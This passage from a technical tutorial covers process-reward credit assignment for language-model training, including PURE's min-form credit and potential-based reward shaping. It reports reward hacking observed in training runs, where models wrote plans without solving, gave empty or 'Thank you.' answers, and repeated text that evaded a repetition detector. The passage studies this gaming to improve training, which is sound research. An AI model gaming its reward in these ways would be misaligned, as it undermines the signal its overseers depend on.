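The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores, and the weights in a response add up to 1. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight, every other reward goes to zero, and summing the rewards gives the $G_k$ above. As $T$ grows, the weights become equal and the sum approaches the mean score.

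| | Minimum | Total at $T = 0.1$ | Total at $T = 1$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

At $T = 0.1$, Response B's returns-to-go are 0.23 for each of the first four steps and 0.08 for the fifth. The fifth step still gets a little credit because its score of 0.3 is close to the minimum.

*Stop Summation* illustrates the difference with a response from a real training run. The response had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, and the PRM's scores ranged from 0.99 to −0.70. With plain summing, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns, including a correct step that the PRM had scored 0.90. An update on these returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely. With the transform at $T = 1$, all nine returns were negative, and the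 first incorrect step had the lowest.

The total at $T = 1$ was only −0.14, though, far from the true minimum of −0.70. At $T = 0.1$, the temperature PURE uses in training, the same scores give a total of about −0.66, and the first five steps are penalized almost equally.

### Credit for a step that sets a new low

The PRM in that example gave bad steps negative scores, so a return of zero was better than the return of the worst step. Many PRMs instead output probabilities, which are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible return.

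The first two steps of Response A score 0.9 and 0.8. The model could then write the original third step, which scores 0.9, or a mistaken one that scores 0.3.

| Third step | Change in the minimum | Min-form credit | PURE at $T = 0.1$ | PURE at $T = 0.1$, with 0.5 subtracted from every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Mistaken (0.3) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

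When the scores are probabilities, the mistaken third step gets more credit than the good one, so the update favours the mistake. A baseline would not change this, because both steps start from the same state and their credits would shift equally. The first two steps do get a sensible signal, since the mistake lowers their credit from about 0.8 to 0.3.

Subtracting 0.5 from every score restores the right order here. This shift would penalize each step if the scores were summed, but it lowers every response's minimum by exactly 0.5 regardless of length, so it has no effect on the objective. Anyone who applies PURE's transform to a PRM that outputs probabilities should therefore shift the scores first, so that mistakes fall below zero.

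The shift doesn't make the credit exact. Let $m$ be the lowest score before step $k$, and $F$ the lowest score from step $k$ onward. If $F$ is below $m$, the minimum changes by $F - m$, but min-form credit gives $F$, which is off by $m$. Otherwise the minimum doesn't change, and the credit is correctly 0. If good steps score above zero and mistakes below it, both $F$ and $F - m$ are negative for a first mistake, so the credit at least has the right sign. But if $F$ is positive and below $m$, the credit is positive even though the minimum fell.

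The error comes from leaving past rewards out of the return-to-go, which is valid only if those rewards were fixed before the model chose the current token. In PURE, the weight on an early step depends on the scores of all later steps. At $T = 0.1$, the second step of the original Response A has a transformed reward of 0.46. If the third step scores 0.3 instead of 0.9, the second step's transformed reward drops to 0.005, but the third step's return-to-go doesn't include that drop.

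### Exact credit for a minimum

The solution is to use rewards that are fixed as soon as each step ends. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general recipe for objectives that aren't sums. For a minimum, they add the lowest score so far to the state and reward each step by how much it changes that number:

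$$r_1 = u_1, \qquad r_k = \min(0,\ u_k - m_{k-1}), \qquad m_k = \min(u_1, \dots, u_k).$$

Each reward after the first is the new running minimum minus the old one. Response A's rewards are 0.9, −0.1 and 0, and Response B's are 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7 and 0. The intermediate minimums cancel in the sum, so the total reward equals the lowest step score, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected return under the new rewards as under the original objective, so the policy gradient theorem applies as usual.

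The state includes the running minimum because the best next action can depend on it. In one example, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One of the two next actions usually gives 1 but gives −2 a tenth of the time. This action is better after a 1. After a −1, the minimum can't rise above −1 and this action could lower it to −2, so the other action is better.

For a language model, the state is the whole prefix, and a fixed PRM always gives the same prefix the same scores, so the state already determines the running minimum. A critic would still have to infer the minimum from the text, and would probably learn faster if it received it as an input.

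Without a critic, a trainer can give every token the response's minimum step score. This credit differs from the return-to-go of Nägele and colleagues' rewards by $m_{k-1}$, the running minimum before the current step. Because $m_{k-1}$ is fixed before the model writes the step, it is a valid baseline, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually reduces noise. In Response B, for example, subtracting it gives the fifth step 0 instead of 0.2.

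Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, were interested in problems such as routing data through a network, where the slowest link limits the speed of the whole path. They change the value function's learning rule so that an action's value is the smaller of its immediate reward and the value of what follows, instead of their sum. They point out that this may not give the true expected minimum if rewards or transitions are random.

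The same problem arises when a language model samples its own next steps. Suppose a step scores 0.5, and the lowest score in the rest of the response will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The value of the rest is 0.5, so the update gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The true expected minimum is 0.25, since the lowest score in the whole response is either 0 or 0.5.

Nägele and colleagues also tested their approach with PPO on a simulated spacecraft landing with a penalty for the highest speed reached. Agents trained on the exact objective consistently found a better balance between landing well and flying slowly than agents trained on a summed speed penalty. *Stop Summation* doesn't compare PURE's transform with an exact version, so its experiments don't show how much the approximation reduces performance.

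### PURE on competition mathematics

PURE's developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. They tested it by using the sum of its transformed scores to choose among 1,024 sampled answers per problem. The chosen answer was correct on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer.

They then trained three models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight responses per problem and $T = 0.1$. They trained each model once with only the PRM's scores, once with only verified answers and once with both. In the combined runs, a random 10% of the problems had known answers. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of competition-level problems.

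| Model | Before training | PRM only | Verified answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM alone did about as well as training with verified answers for every problem. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, the runs with a PRM reached the accuracy of the verified-answer run in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the PRM with verified answers did best on all three models.

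The 53.3 needs some caution. Most of the five-point lead over verified answers comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, on which the combined run solved 33 and the verified-answer run 24. On the other four tests, the two runs average 46.0 and 45.3. For the other two models, the combined run leads by more than three points even without AMC23, so the general pattern holds up better than the headline number. (The 49.3 is also slightly uncertain, because the five published scores behind it average 48.3.)

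These are also the best checkpoints from each run, chosen from those saved every 50 training steps. That choice matters most for the runs with only a PRM, because all of them eventually collapsed into reward hacking. On the Qwen2.5-Math models this happened around step 270, when PRM rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Stopping before that point requires problems with known answers, even if training doesn't use them.

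Both runs that used plain summing, one with verified answers and one without, collapsed much sooner, at step 25. By step 80 their average accuracy was around 30%, well below the model's 39.5% before training.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using the minimum, because PURE's transform also keeps a response's total within the range of a single step score, which plain summing doesn't do. In the nine-step example, the first step's return was 2.54 with summing and −0.14 with the transform at $T = 1$. A mean would also limit the total, but *Stop Summation* did not test one.

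Its temperature experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B for 230 steps at three temperatures. Average accuracy was 42.8 at $T = 0.01$, 45.6 at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8 at $T = 1$. At $T = 1$, the total in the nine-step example was roughly halfway between the mean and the minimum, but accuracy still rose from the model's original 38.6. Limiting the total may account for much of the stability.

The experiment is weaker evidence about which temperature is best. Most of the gap between $T = 0.01$ and $T = 0.1$ comes from two problems on AMC23 and two on AIME24, a test with 30 problems. The scores at $T = 0.1$ are identical to the PRM-only scores in the main results, although *Stop Summation* labels this experiment as using both rewards. One of the two entries is probably mislabelled.

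### Planning without solving, and empty responses

In the runs with summed credit, the model learned to plan without solving anything. When asked for the value of $1/\cos^2 10^\circ + 1/\sin^2 20^\circ + 1/\sin^2 40^\circ$, it listed seven steps, such as converting cotangents to tangents and applying known identities, but never calculated a value. Planning steps make few claims that could be wrong, so the PRM scores them highly. With min-form credit, adding more planning steps doesn't help, because another good step can't raise the minimum.

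The runs that used PURE with only a PRM failed differently: the model learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether another step follows. "Thank you." gets a high score because it contains no mistake and would be a harmless opening to a longer response. If that score is 0.95, the response ranks above Response A, whose lowest score is 0.8.

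Changing how the scores are combined can't fix this, because the minimum, last score, mean and product are all the same when a response has only one step. Checking responses against verified answers prevents the problem, since an empty response is always wrong. Training stayed stable with answers for 10% of the problems. A PRM that accurately estimated the chance of success could also help if its input showed that the response had ended, because it would then give an empty response a score close to zero.

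(*Stop Summation* also describes models that wrote their whole solution as a single step, which it attributes to the choice of baseline.)

Using the minimum step score doesn't discourage repetition either, as long as each repeat scores at least as well as the worst step. In one PURE run that used both rewards and doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. PURE's developers tried treating such responses as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.

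A newer test suggests that the choice of PRM matters as much as the credit rule. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained policies with min-form credit from two PRMs. One was trained on human-labelled solutions, and the other on the same solutions with a language model's own judgement of where the first error was in place of the labels. Training with the human-labelled PRM was prone to rapid reward hacking. Hacking was less frequent and less severe with the unlabelled PRM, which gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a 4% gain in accuracy over training with verified answers.

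### Noise and the number of steps

A minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it creates a milder incentive to write fewer steps. Suppose each score is random noise, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The minimum of $n$ scores is above $x$ only if every score is, which has probability $(1-x)^n$. The expected minimum is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(u_1, \dots, u_n)] = \int_0^1 (1-x)^n\, dx = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

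This is 0.5 for one step, 0.25 for three steps and about 0.05 for twenty, although the steps are equally good on average.

Real scores carry information, so the effect is smaller. If correct steps score uniformly between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum is 0.85 for three steps and 0.81 for twenty. Occasional large errors matter more. If each correct step has an independent 2% chance of getting a very low score from the PRM, 10% of correct five-step solutions and 55% of correct forty-step solutions will contain at least one such score. These figures are somewhat too high because errors within a response tend to be correlated, but the risk is still greater for long solutions.

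Min-form credit also gives the model no incentive to recover from a mistake. Once a step scores 0.2, no later step can raise the minimum, even if the model corrects the error and reaches the right answer. Pan and colleagues describe the focus on the weakest step as a strength, since good steps can't compensate for a wrong one. That focus is reasonable for a proof but less suitable for a model that explores, checks its work and corrects itself, unless a reward for a verified answer also credits the correction.

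### The same credit for every token

The last step score, or the mean or product of all the step scores, can also serve as the reward for a whole response. The simplest method is to assign that reward to the final token. Without discounting, every token then has the same return, as with an outcome reward.

For a group of Responses A and B, using the minimum, last, mean or product of each response's step scores gives the same GRPO advantages, +1 and −1, as the outcome reward.

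In larger groups, the worst, last and average step scores can rank the responses differently. They can also give different scores to responses that all have the wrong answer, which an outcome reward can't do. Whether that helps depends on how well the PRM ranks failed attempts.

Nägele and colleagues' method can restore credit for individual steps. Each step's reward is the value of the reduction after that step minus its value before it, with the value before the first step set to zero. For Response B, this gives the following rewards.

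| Reduction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.085 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.58 | −0.10 | 0.04 |

As with the minimum, these rewards have the same expected gradient as giving every token the total, usually with less noise. (For the last score, the rewards are differences between neighbouring scores. In the theory of reward shaping, these are the extra rewards from a state function that isn't reset to zero at the end of the response.)

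### Matching the reduction to the PRM

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right way to combine step scores depends on what the PRM learned to estimate. It considers the product and the minimum reasonable when each score is the probability that a step is correct, and recommends the last score when each is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

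When a PRM's step scores estimate the chance of success, the last score summarizes a response better than the product or minimum, because it already takes all the earlier steps into account. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a hard problem after each of the first four steps, then completes the solution correctly and reaches 100%. The product is 0.06 and the minimum is 0.5, although the solution is right. The last score is 1. A perfect PRM of this kind would always give a finished response a last score of 1 or 0, the same as an outcome reward, so the last score is most useful where no program can check the answer.

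The last score is a poor choice for a PRM that judges each step separately. Adding one more restatement to the end of Response B could raise its last score from 0.3 to 0.9, even though its answer would still be wrong.

The product of the step scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the logarithms of the scores, which ranks individual responses the same way but can favour a different policy. Suppose one policy writes responses with products of 0.81 and 0.01 equally often, and another always gets 0.3. The first has the higher average product (0.41 against 0.3), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−1.2 against −2.4) because the logarithm penalizes very low products heavily.

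With scores of this kind, the mean estimates the fraction of steps that are correct. This suits tasks where each step has some value and one bad step doesn't ruin the result. It suits mathematics less well, because a single error can make the answer wrong. Padding a response with restatements can still raise the mean, but the gain is limited. Five restatements raise Response B's mean from 0.64 to 0.77, and more than 34 raise it above Response A's 0.87.

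Zhang and colleagues tested the last step score, the product of the step scores and the minimum step score by using each to choose the best of eight solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for six of their PRMs. Choosing the most common answer instead gave an average accuracy of 66.2.

| PRM | Training labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
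|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Chance of success | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Chance of success | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Chance of success | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Chance of success | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Chance of success, filtered by a language model's step checks | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

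Zhang and colleagues conclude that the last score works significantly better for PRMs trained on chances of success, but these averages are only weak evidence for that. Just one of the four PRMs trained purely on such labels did best with the last score. The two PRMs whose labels involved checking individual steps did better with the product or minimum, as expected. Most of the gaps are about a point or less, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd they almost disappear when a 72-billion-parameter model writes the solutions (69.3, 69.5 and 69.4).

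Choosing among eight finished solutions is also a much easier test than training. The model that wrote them had no opportunity to learn which responses the PRM scores highly, so padding and empty responses are rarely a problem. A reduction that does well in this test could still fail in reinforcement learning.

They also found that for several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, more than 40% of responses had their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. These PRMs' scores largely reflected the answer instead of the reasoning. When the lowest score is on the final step, min-form credit gives every step the same return, so PURE gives no more information about where a solution went wrong than an outcome reward does.

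## Potential-based shaping: the theorem and its conditions

Using the sum, minimum or mean of the step scores as a reward changes which responses have the highest return. A trainer may instead want step rewards that guide learning but leave the best policy the same as under the outcome reward alone. Researchers call adding such rewards reward shaping, and its main theorem dates from 1999.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

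In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each circle included a stretch that led towards the goal.

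Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a line of four positions with the goal after the last one. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, so the direct route from the first position has a total reward of 97. Suppose each of the three forward moves between positions gets a bonus of 3. A forward move then has a reward of 2 and a backward move still has a reward of −1, so each trip forward and back adds 1 to the total. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by making another round trip.

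Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this. A round trip now lowers the total reward by 2, just as it did without any bonus. The direct route earns 106, and every route, with or without detours, earns 9 more than it did without the bonus. The bonus for each move is now the number assigned to the new position minus the number assigned to the old one. These numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well.

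### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. Let $M$ be a decision process with discount $\gamma$ and reward $R(s, a, s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Let $M'$ be the same process with reward $R + F$. The bonus $F$ is potential-based if there is a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a real number, its potential, such that

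$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every transition out of a non-final state.

If $F$ is potential-based, $M$ and $M'$ have the same optimal policies (sufficiency). For any other $F$, there are some transition probabilities and some reward $R$ for which the bonus changes the optimal policies (necessity).

When $\gamma = 1$, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, after which there are no more rewards. A token limit ensures this for a language model.

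### Sufficiency by telescoping

Treat each step of a response as one action. Write $s_0$ for the prompt and $s_k$ for the prompt plus the first $k$ steps, so that step $k$ leads from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$ and earns $r_k$. The shaped return of a response with $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{k-1}\left(r_k + \gamma\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\right) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0).$$

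The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the response reaches the state and a minus sign when it leaves it. Both terms are multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel.

The potential of the prompt, $\Phi(s_0)$, is fixed before the model writes anything. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping lowers the return of every response by $\Phi(s_0)$. The expected return of every policy falls by the same amount, so their ranking can't change.

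### Sufficiency by the Bellman equation

The second proof works one state at a time. Let $Q^*_M(s, a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*_M(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_M(s', a')\right].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation. Since $\Phi(s')$ doesn't depend on $a'$, it can move inside the maximum:

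$$Q^*_M(s, a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q^*_M(s', a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right].$$

The first three terms in the expectation are the shaped reward, so the function $Q^*_M - \Phi$ satisfies the Bellman equation of $M'$. Only one function does, which gives

$$Q^*_{M'}(s, a) = Q^*_M(s, a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. This argument requires the final state's potential to be 0, because the value after the end of a response is 0 in both processes and satisfies the identity only if $\Phi$ is 0 there.

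The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, as Klassen notes. A policy that falls short of the optimum by 0.1 in $M$ therefore also falls short by 0.1 in $M'$. The advantage $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ is unchanged too, because shaping lowers both terms by $\Phi(s)$.

### What necessity claims

With no discount, a bonus must have this form to be safe in every process. To see why, suppose two routes lead from one state to the same later state, and the bonuses add up to 1 on the first route and 0 on the second. If we choose $R$ so that the second route earns 0.5 more, that route is better in $M$, but the bonuses make the first route better in $M'$.

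A safe bonus must therefore have the same total on any two routes between the same states. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the total on any route from the start to $s$. One more transition, to $s'$, adds $F$, so $F = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the potential form with $\gamma = 1$. The original bicycle bonus fails this test because a route with a loop earns more than the same route without it.

A bonus can be harmless without being potential-based, despite the necessity result. For example, a bonus of 1 for the wrong action does no harm if the right action earns 10 more. Ng and colleagues claim that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. The potential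 form matters most when the designer doesn't know the task's transitions and rewards in advance.

### Discounts and bounds

The terms cancel only if the bonus and the return use the same $\gamma$. If the code computes the bonus with $\gamma = 0.95$ but adds up rewards without a discount, each intermediate state contributes $0.95\,\Phi$ on arrival and $-\Phi$ on departure. When the potential is the PRM's latest score, an extra step scored 0.9 then lowers the return by 0.045, so the bonus becomes a length penalty. The opposite mistake, using $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in a discounted return, adds a small amount to the return for each such step.

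This is a realistic risk, because some language-model training code mixes two discounts. Per-token and per-step discounts also differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward shrinks by about a third over a 40-token step, but a single factor of 0.99 in the bonus shrinks the new state's potential by only 1%. Setting $\gamma = 1$ everywhere avoids both problems.

If a process never ends, the leftover term $\gamma^K\Phi(s_K)$ has to vanish as $K$ grows. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) therefore assumes a bounded potential and a discount below 1. With a discount of 0.95, a potential that doubled at every step would make the term grow instead. This condition rarely matters for language models, because responses are finite and PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

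### The terminal potential

The leftover term does matter when a process can end in different ways. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

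The bonus here has exactly the potential form. Ng and colleagues ruled out shaping rewards for actions in a goal state, but Grześ points out that this doesn't specify the potential of the goal itself, which enters the bonus for the transition into the goal. He proposes setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. This includes episodes that stop at a time limit, so a response cut off at the token limit also needs a terminal potential of zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in an episode that continues.

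When $\gamma = 1$, any constant potential shared by all final states works as well as zero. Grześ derives this from a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Arrivals and departures balance at every intermediate state, so the potentials of those states cancel. The potentials of the final states remain, weighted by the probability of ending in each. Those probabilities add up to 1, so a shared constant changes every policy's return by the same amount. In Klassen's corridor, the goal can have a potential of 9 because there is only one goal.

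With a discount below 1, a non-zero constant no longer works, because its weight, $\gamma^K$, depends on the number of steps $K$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a terminal potential of 1 adds 0.86 to a three-step response and 0.77 to a five-step response. A positive constant therefore favours short responses, and a negative one favours long responses.

### The running example with a potential

Let the potential of a prefix be the PRM's score for its latest step, the potential of the prompt be 0.5, and $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the shaping reward at each step of Responses A and B, first with the terminal potential set to zero and then with it set to the last step's score.

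| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, terminal potential 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.8 | | | −0.5 |
| Response B, terminal potential 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Response A, last score kept | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | | | 0.4 |
| Response B, last score kept | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

With a terminal potential of zero, the correct and wrong responses have the same total shaping reward, so only the outcome reward can separate them. Adding outcome rewards of 1 and 0 gives totals of 0.5 and −0.5, the same difference of 1 as without shaping.

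Response A's third step is correct but receives a shaping reward of −0.8, which cancels the shaping rewards from the first two steps and also subtracts the prompt's potential. Adding the outcome reward of 1 brings the step's total to 0.2.

If the code leaves the last score in place, the totals are 0.4 and −0.2, each equal to the last step score minus 0.5. The trainer then optimizes the last step score as well as the outcome, so adding a well-scored restatement at the end again increases the total.

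Giving the last transition no shaping reward doesn't solve the problem either. Grześ had proposed this but later found that it only moves the problem back by one state. Response A's total would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and Response B's would be 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the second-to-last score would determine which response has the higher total.

### Every step reward on text is a potential difference

A text state is the whole prefix, so only one route leads to it, whereas many routes can lead to the same position on a grid or a road. This makes the potential form much less restrictive for text than it first appears. The argument below follows from the definitions above and is not part of Ng and colleagues' theorem.

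Take any step rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and set $\gamma = 1$. Let the potential of a prefix be the sum of the rewards so far:

$$\Phi(s_0) = 0, \qquad \Phi(s_k) = r_1 + \dots + r_k.$$

Each prefix has exactly one history, so this function gives each state a single number. The difference $\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$ is $r_k$, so every possible step reward is a potential difference. That includes the summed step scores that taught Gao and colleagues' model to write empty steps. (A similar potential exists for any discount above zero. It follows the rule $\Phi(s_k) = (\Phi(s_{k-1}) + r_k)/\gamma$.)

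For Response A's raw scores, the potentials after each step are 0.9, 1.7 and 2.6. For Response B's, they are 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.2. Every step's reward has the shaping form, but Response B still gets a higher total because its terminal potential is 3.2 and Response A's is 2.6. Setting both terminal potentials to zero would change the last step's reward to −1.7 for A and −2.9 for B, making both totals zero.

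The key condition for text is therefore that every finished response has the same terminal potential. With $\gamma = 1$, this means the step rewards must add up to the same total in every response.

The condition is also necessary for the step rewards to be safe with every outcome reward. Suppose the step-reward totals of two finished responses differ by $d$, and the outcome reward favours the response with the lower total by $d/2$ and makes all other responses much worse. The response with the lower total is then the best one under the outcome reward alone, but when the step rewards are added, the other response beats it by $d/2$.

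Calling a reward for text "potential-based" therefore doesn't establish that it is safe. A trainer can check by adding up the step rewards, without the outcome reward, for each of a few finished responses to the same prompt. If the totals differ, the step rewards have changed the objective.

Bahrpeyma's generalized reward matching relies on the same principle. It can add any bonus to the reward, as long as it subtracts that bonus by the end of the episode. Suppose the trainer adds each step score in Response B as a bonus and subtracts it at the next step, except for the last score, which it subtracts at the last step itself. The rewards are then 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7 and −0.2, which match the zero-terminal row of the table except that the prompt's potential is 0 instead of 0.5.

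With a particular outcome reward, the shaping totals can differ somewhat without putting a wrong response above a correct one. In the running example with the last score kept, the shaping total lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so every correct response has a total reward of at least 0.5 and every wrong response has at most 0.5.

It can still reverse the order of imperfect policies. Suppose one policy is right half the time and its last score is always 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Another is right 60% of the time with a last score of 0.7, so its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The less accurate policy gets the higher reward. Since no real model solves everything, the order of imperfect policies matters more in training than which policy is optimal.

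The potential also determines how large the change can be. The leftover stays within a range of 1 regardless of response length when the potential is the latest score, but the leftover grows with the number of steps when the potential is the running sum.

For agents that use tools, a potential can depend on the state of the environment instead of the whole transcript. In Ma and colleagues' AppWorld rewards, for example, the potential is the share of acceptance checks passed. Because the terminal potential differs between a complete solution and a half-finished one, their reward adds credit for partial completion to the objective.

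### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how the bonus affects one family of algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s, a)$ and, after each transition, moves the entry for $(s, a)$ towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s', a')$.

Take two learners that see the same transitions. The first receives the shaping reward. The second doesn't, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. The first learner's error is

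$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

The second learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left(Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\right) - \left(Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\right),$$

which is the same number. Both learners therefore make the same update, and their tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state. This covers always taking the best action, taking a random action now and then, and sampling from a softmax over the values.

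In this setting, shaping has the same effect as better starting values, but Wiewiora warns that a bad potential can slow learning. If the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments with optimistic starting values, that time grows only polynomially.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because it makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped process zero, which leaves little to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of -1, so they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

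Bahrpeyma cautions against extending Wiewiora's equivalence to arbitrary learning rules or neural networks. A language model trained with policy gradients has no table of action values to initialize. The nearest counterpart is PPO's critic, but updating the critic for one prefix also changes its predictions for others.

### Potentials that depend on the action

A later extension lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The bonus becomes $\gamma\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$, where $a'$ is the next action. The optimal values fall by $\Phi(s, a)$, which can differ between actions in the same state. As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the agent must therefore add the potential back before it chooses:

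$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\left(Q^*_{M'}(s, a) + \Phi(s, a)\right).$$

A Q-learning agent can easily make this correction, but a policy gradient has no equivalent because it raises the probability of whatever earns a higher return.

An indexing error can introduce this problem. Suppose the code rewards step $k$ with $u_{k+1} - u_k$, using zero for the missing score after the last step. This treats $u_k$ as the potential of the state and action before step $k$ is complete. Response B's rewards are then 0, 0, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.3.

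The return-to-go at each step is the negative of that step's own score. Response B's faulty fourth step has a return-to-go of −0.2, while a good fourth step scored at 0.9 would have −0.9, so the update favours the mistake. Setting the terminal potential to zero doesn't fix this, because the other leftover term, $-u_1$, now depends on what the model wrote in its first step.

### Potentials that change during training

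A trainer may update the PRM while the policy is learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can survive a changing potential if the bonus uses the potential from the time the agent reached each state:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The value added on arriving at a state is the same value subtracted on leaving it, even if the potential function changes in between. The terminal condition still applies.

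The two copies stop cancelling if the code mixes PRM versions. Suppose the code adds an old PRM's score of 0.9 on arrival at Response B's third prefix, then subtracts an updated PRM's score of 0.6 on departure. This leaves 0.3 over. Scoring all of a response with one version avoids this. Bahrpeyma notes that scoring old data consistently with the current potential gives ordinary fixed-potential shaping for as long as that version is in use. The learner then faces a series of shaped problems, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover how well a neural network learns as the shaping changes.

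When the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates, the usual argument applies only if the state includes those estimates. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for the process with this enlarged state doesn't imply one for the original task.

### Converting arbitrary advice

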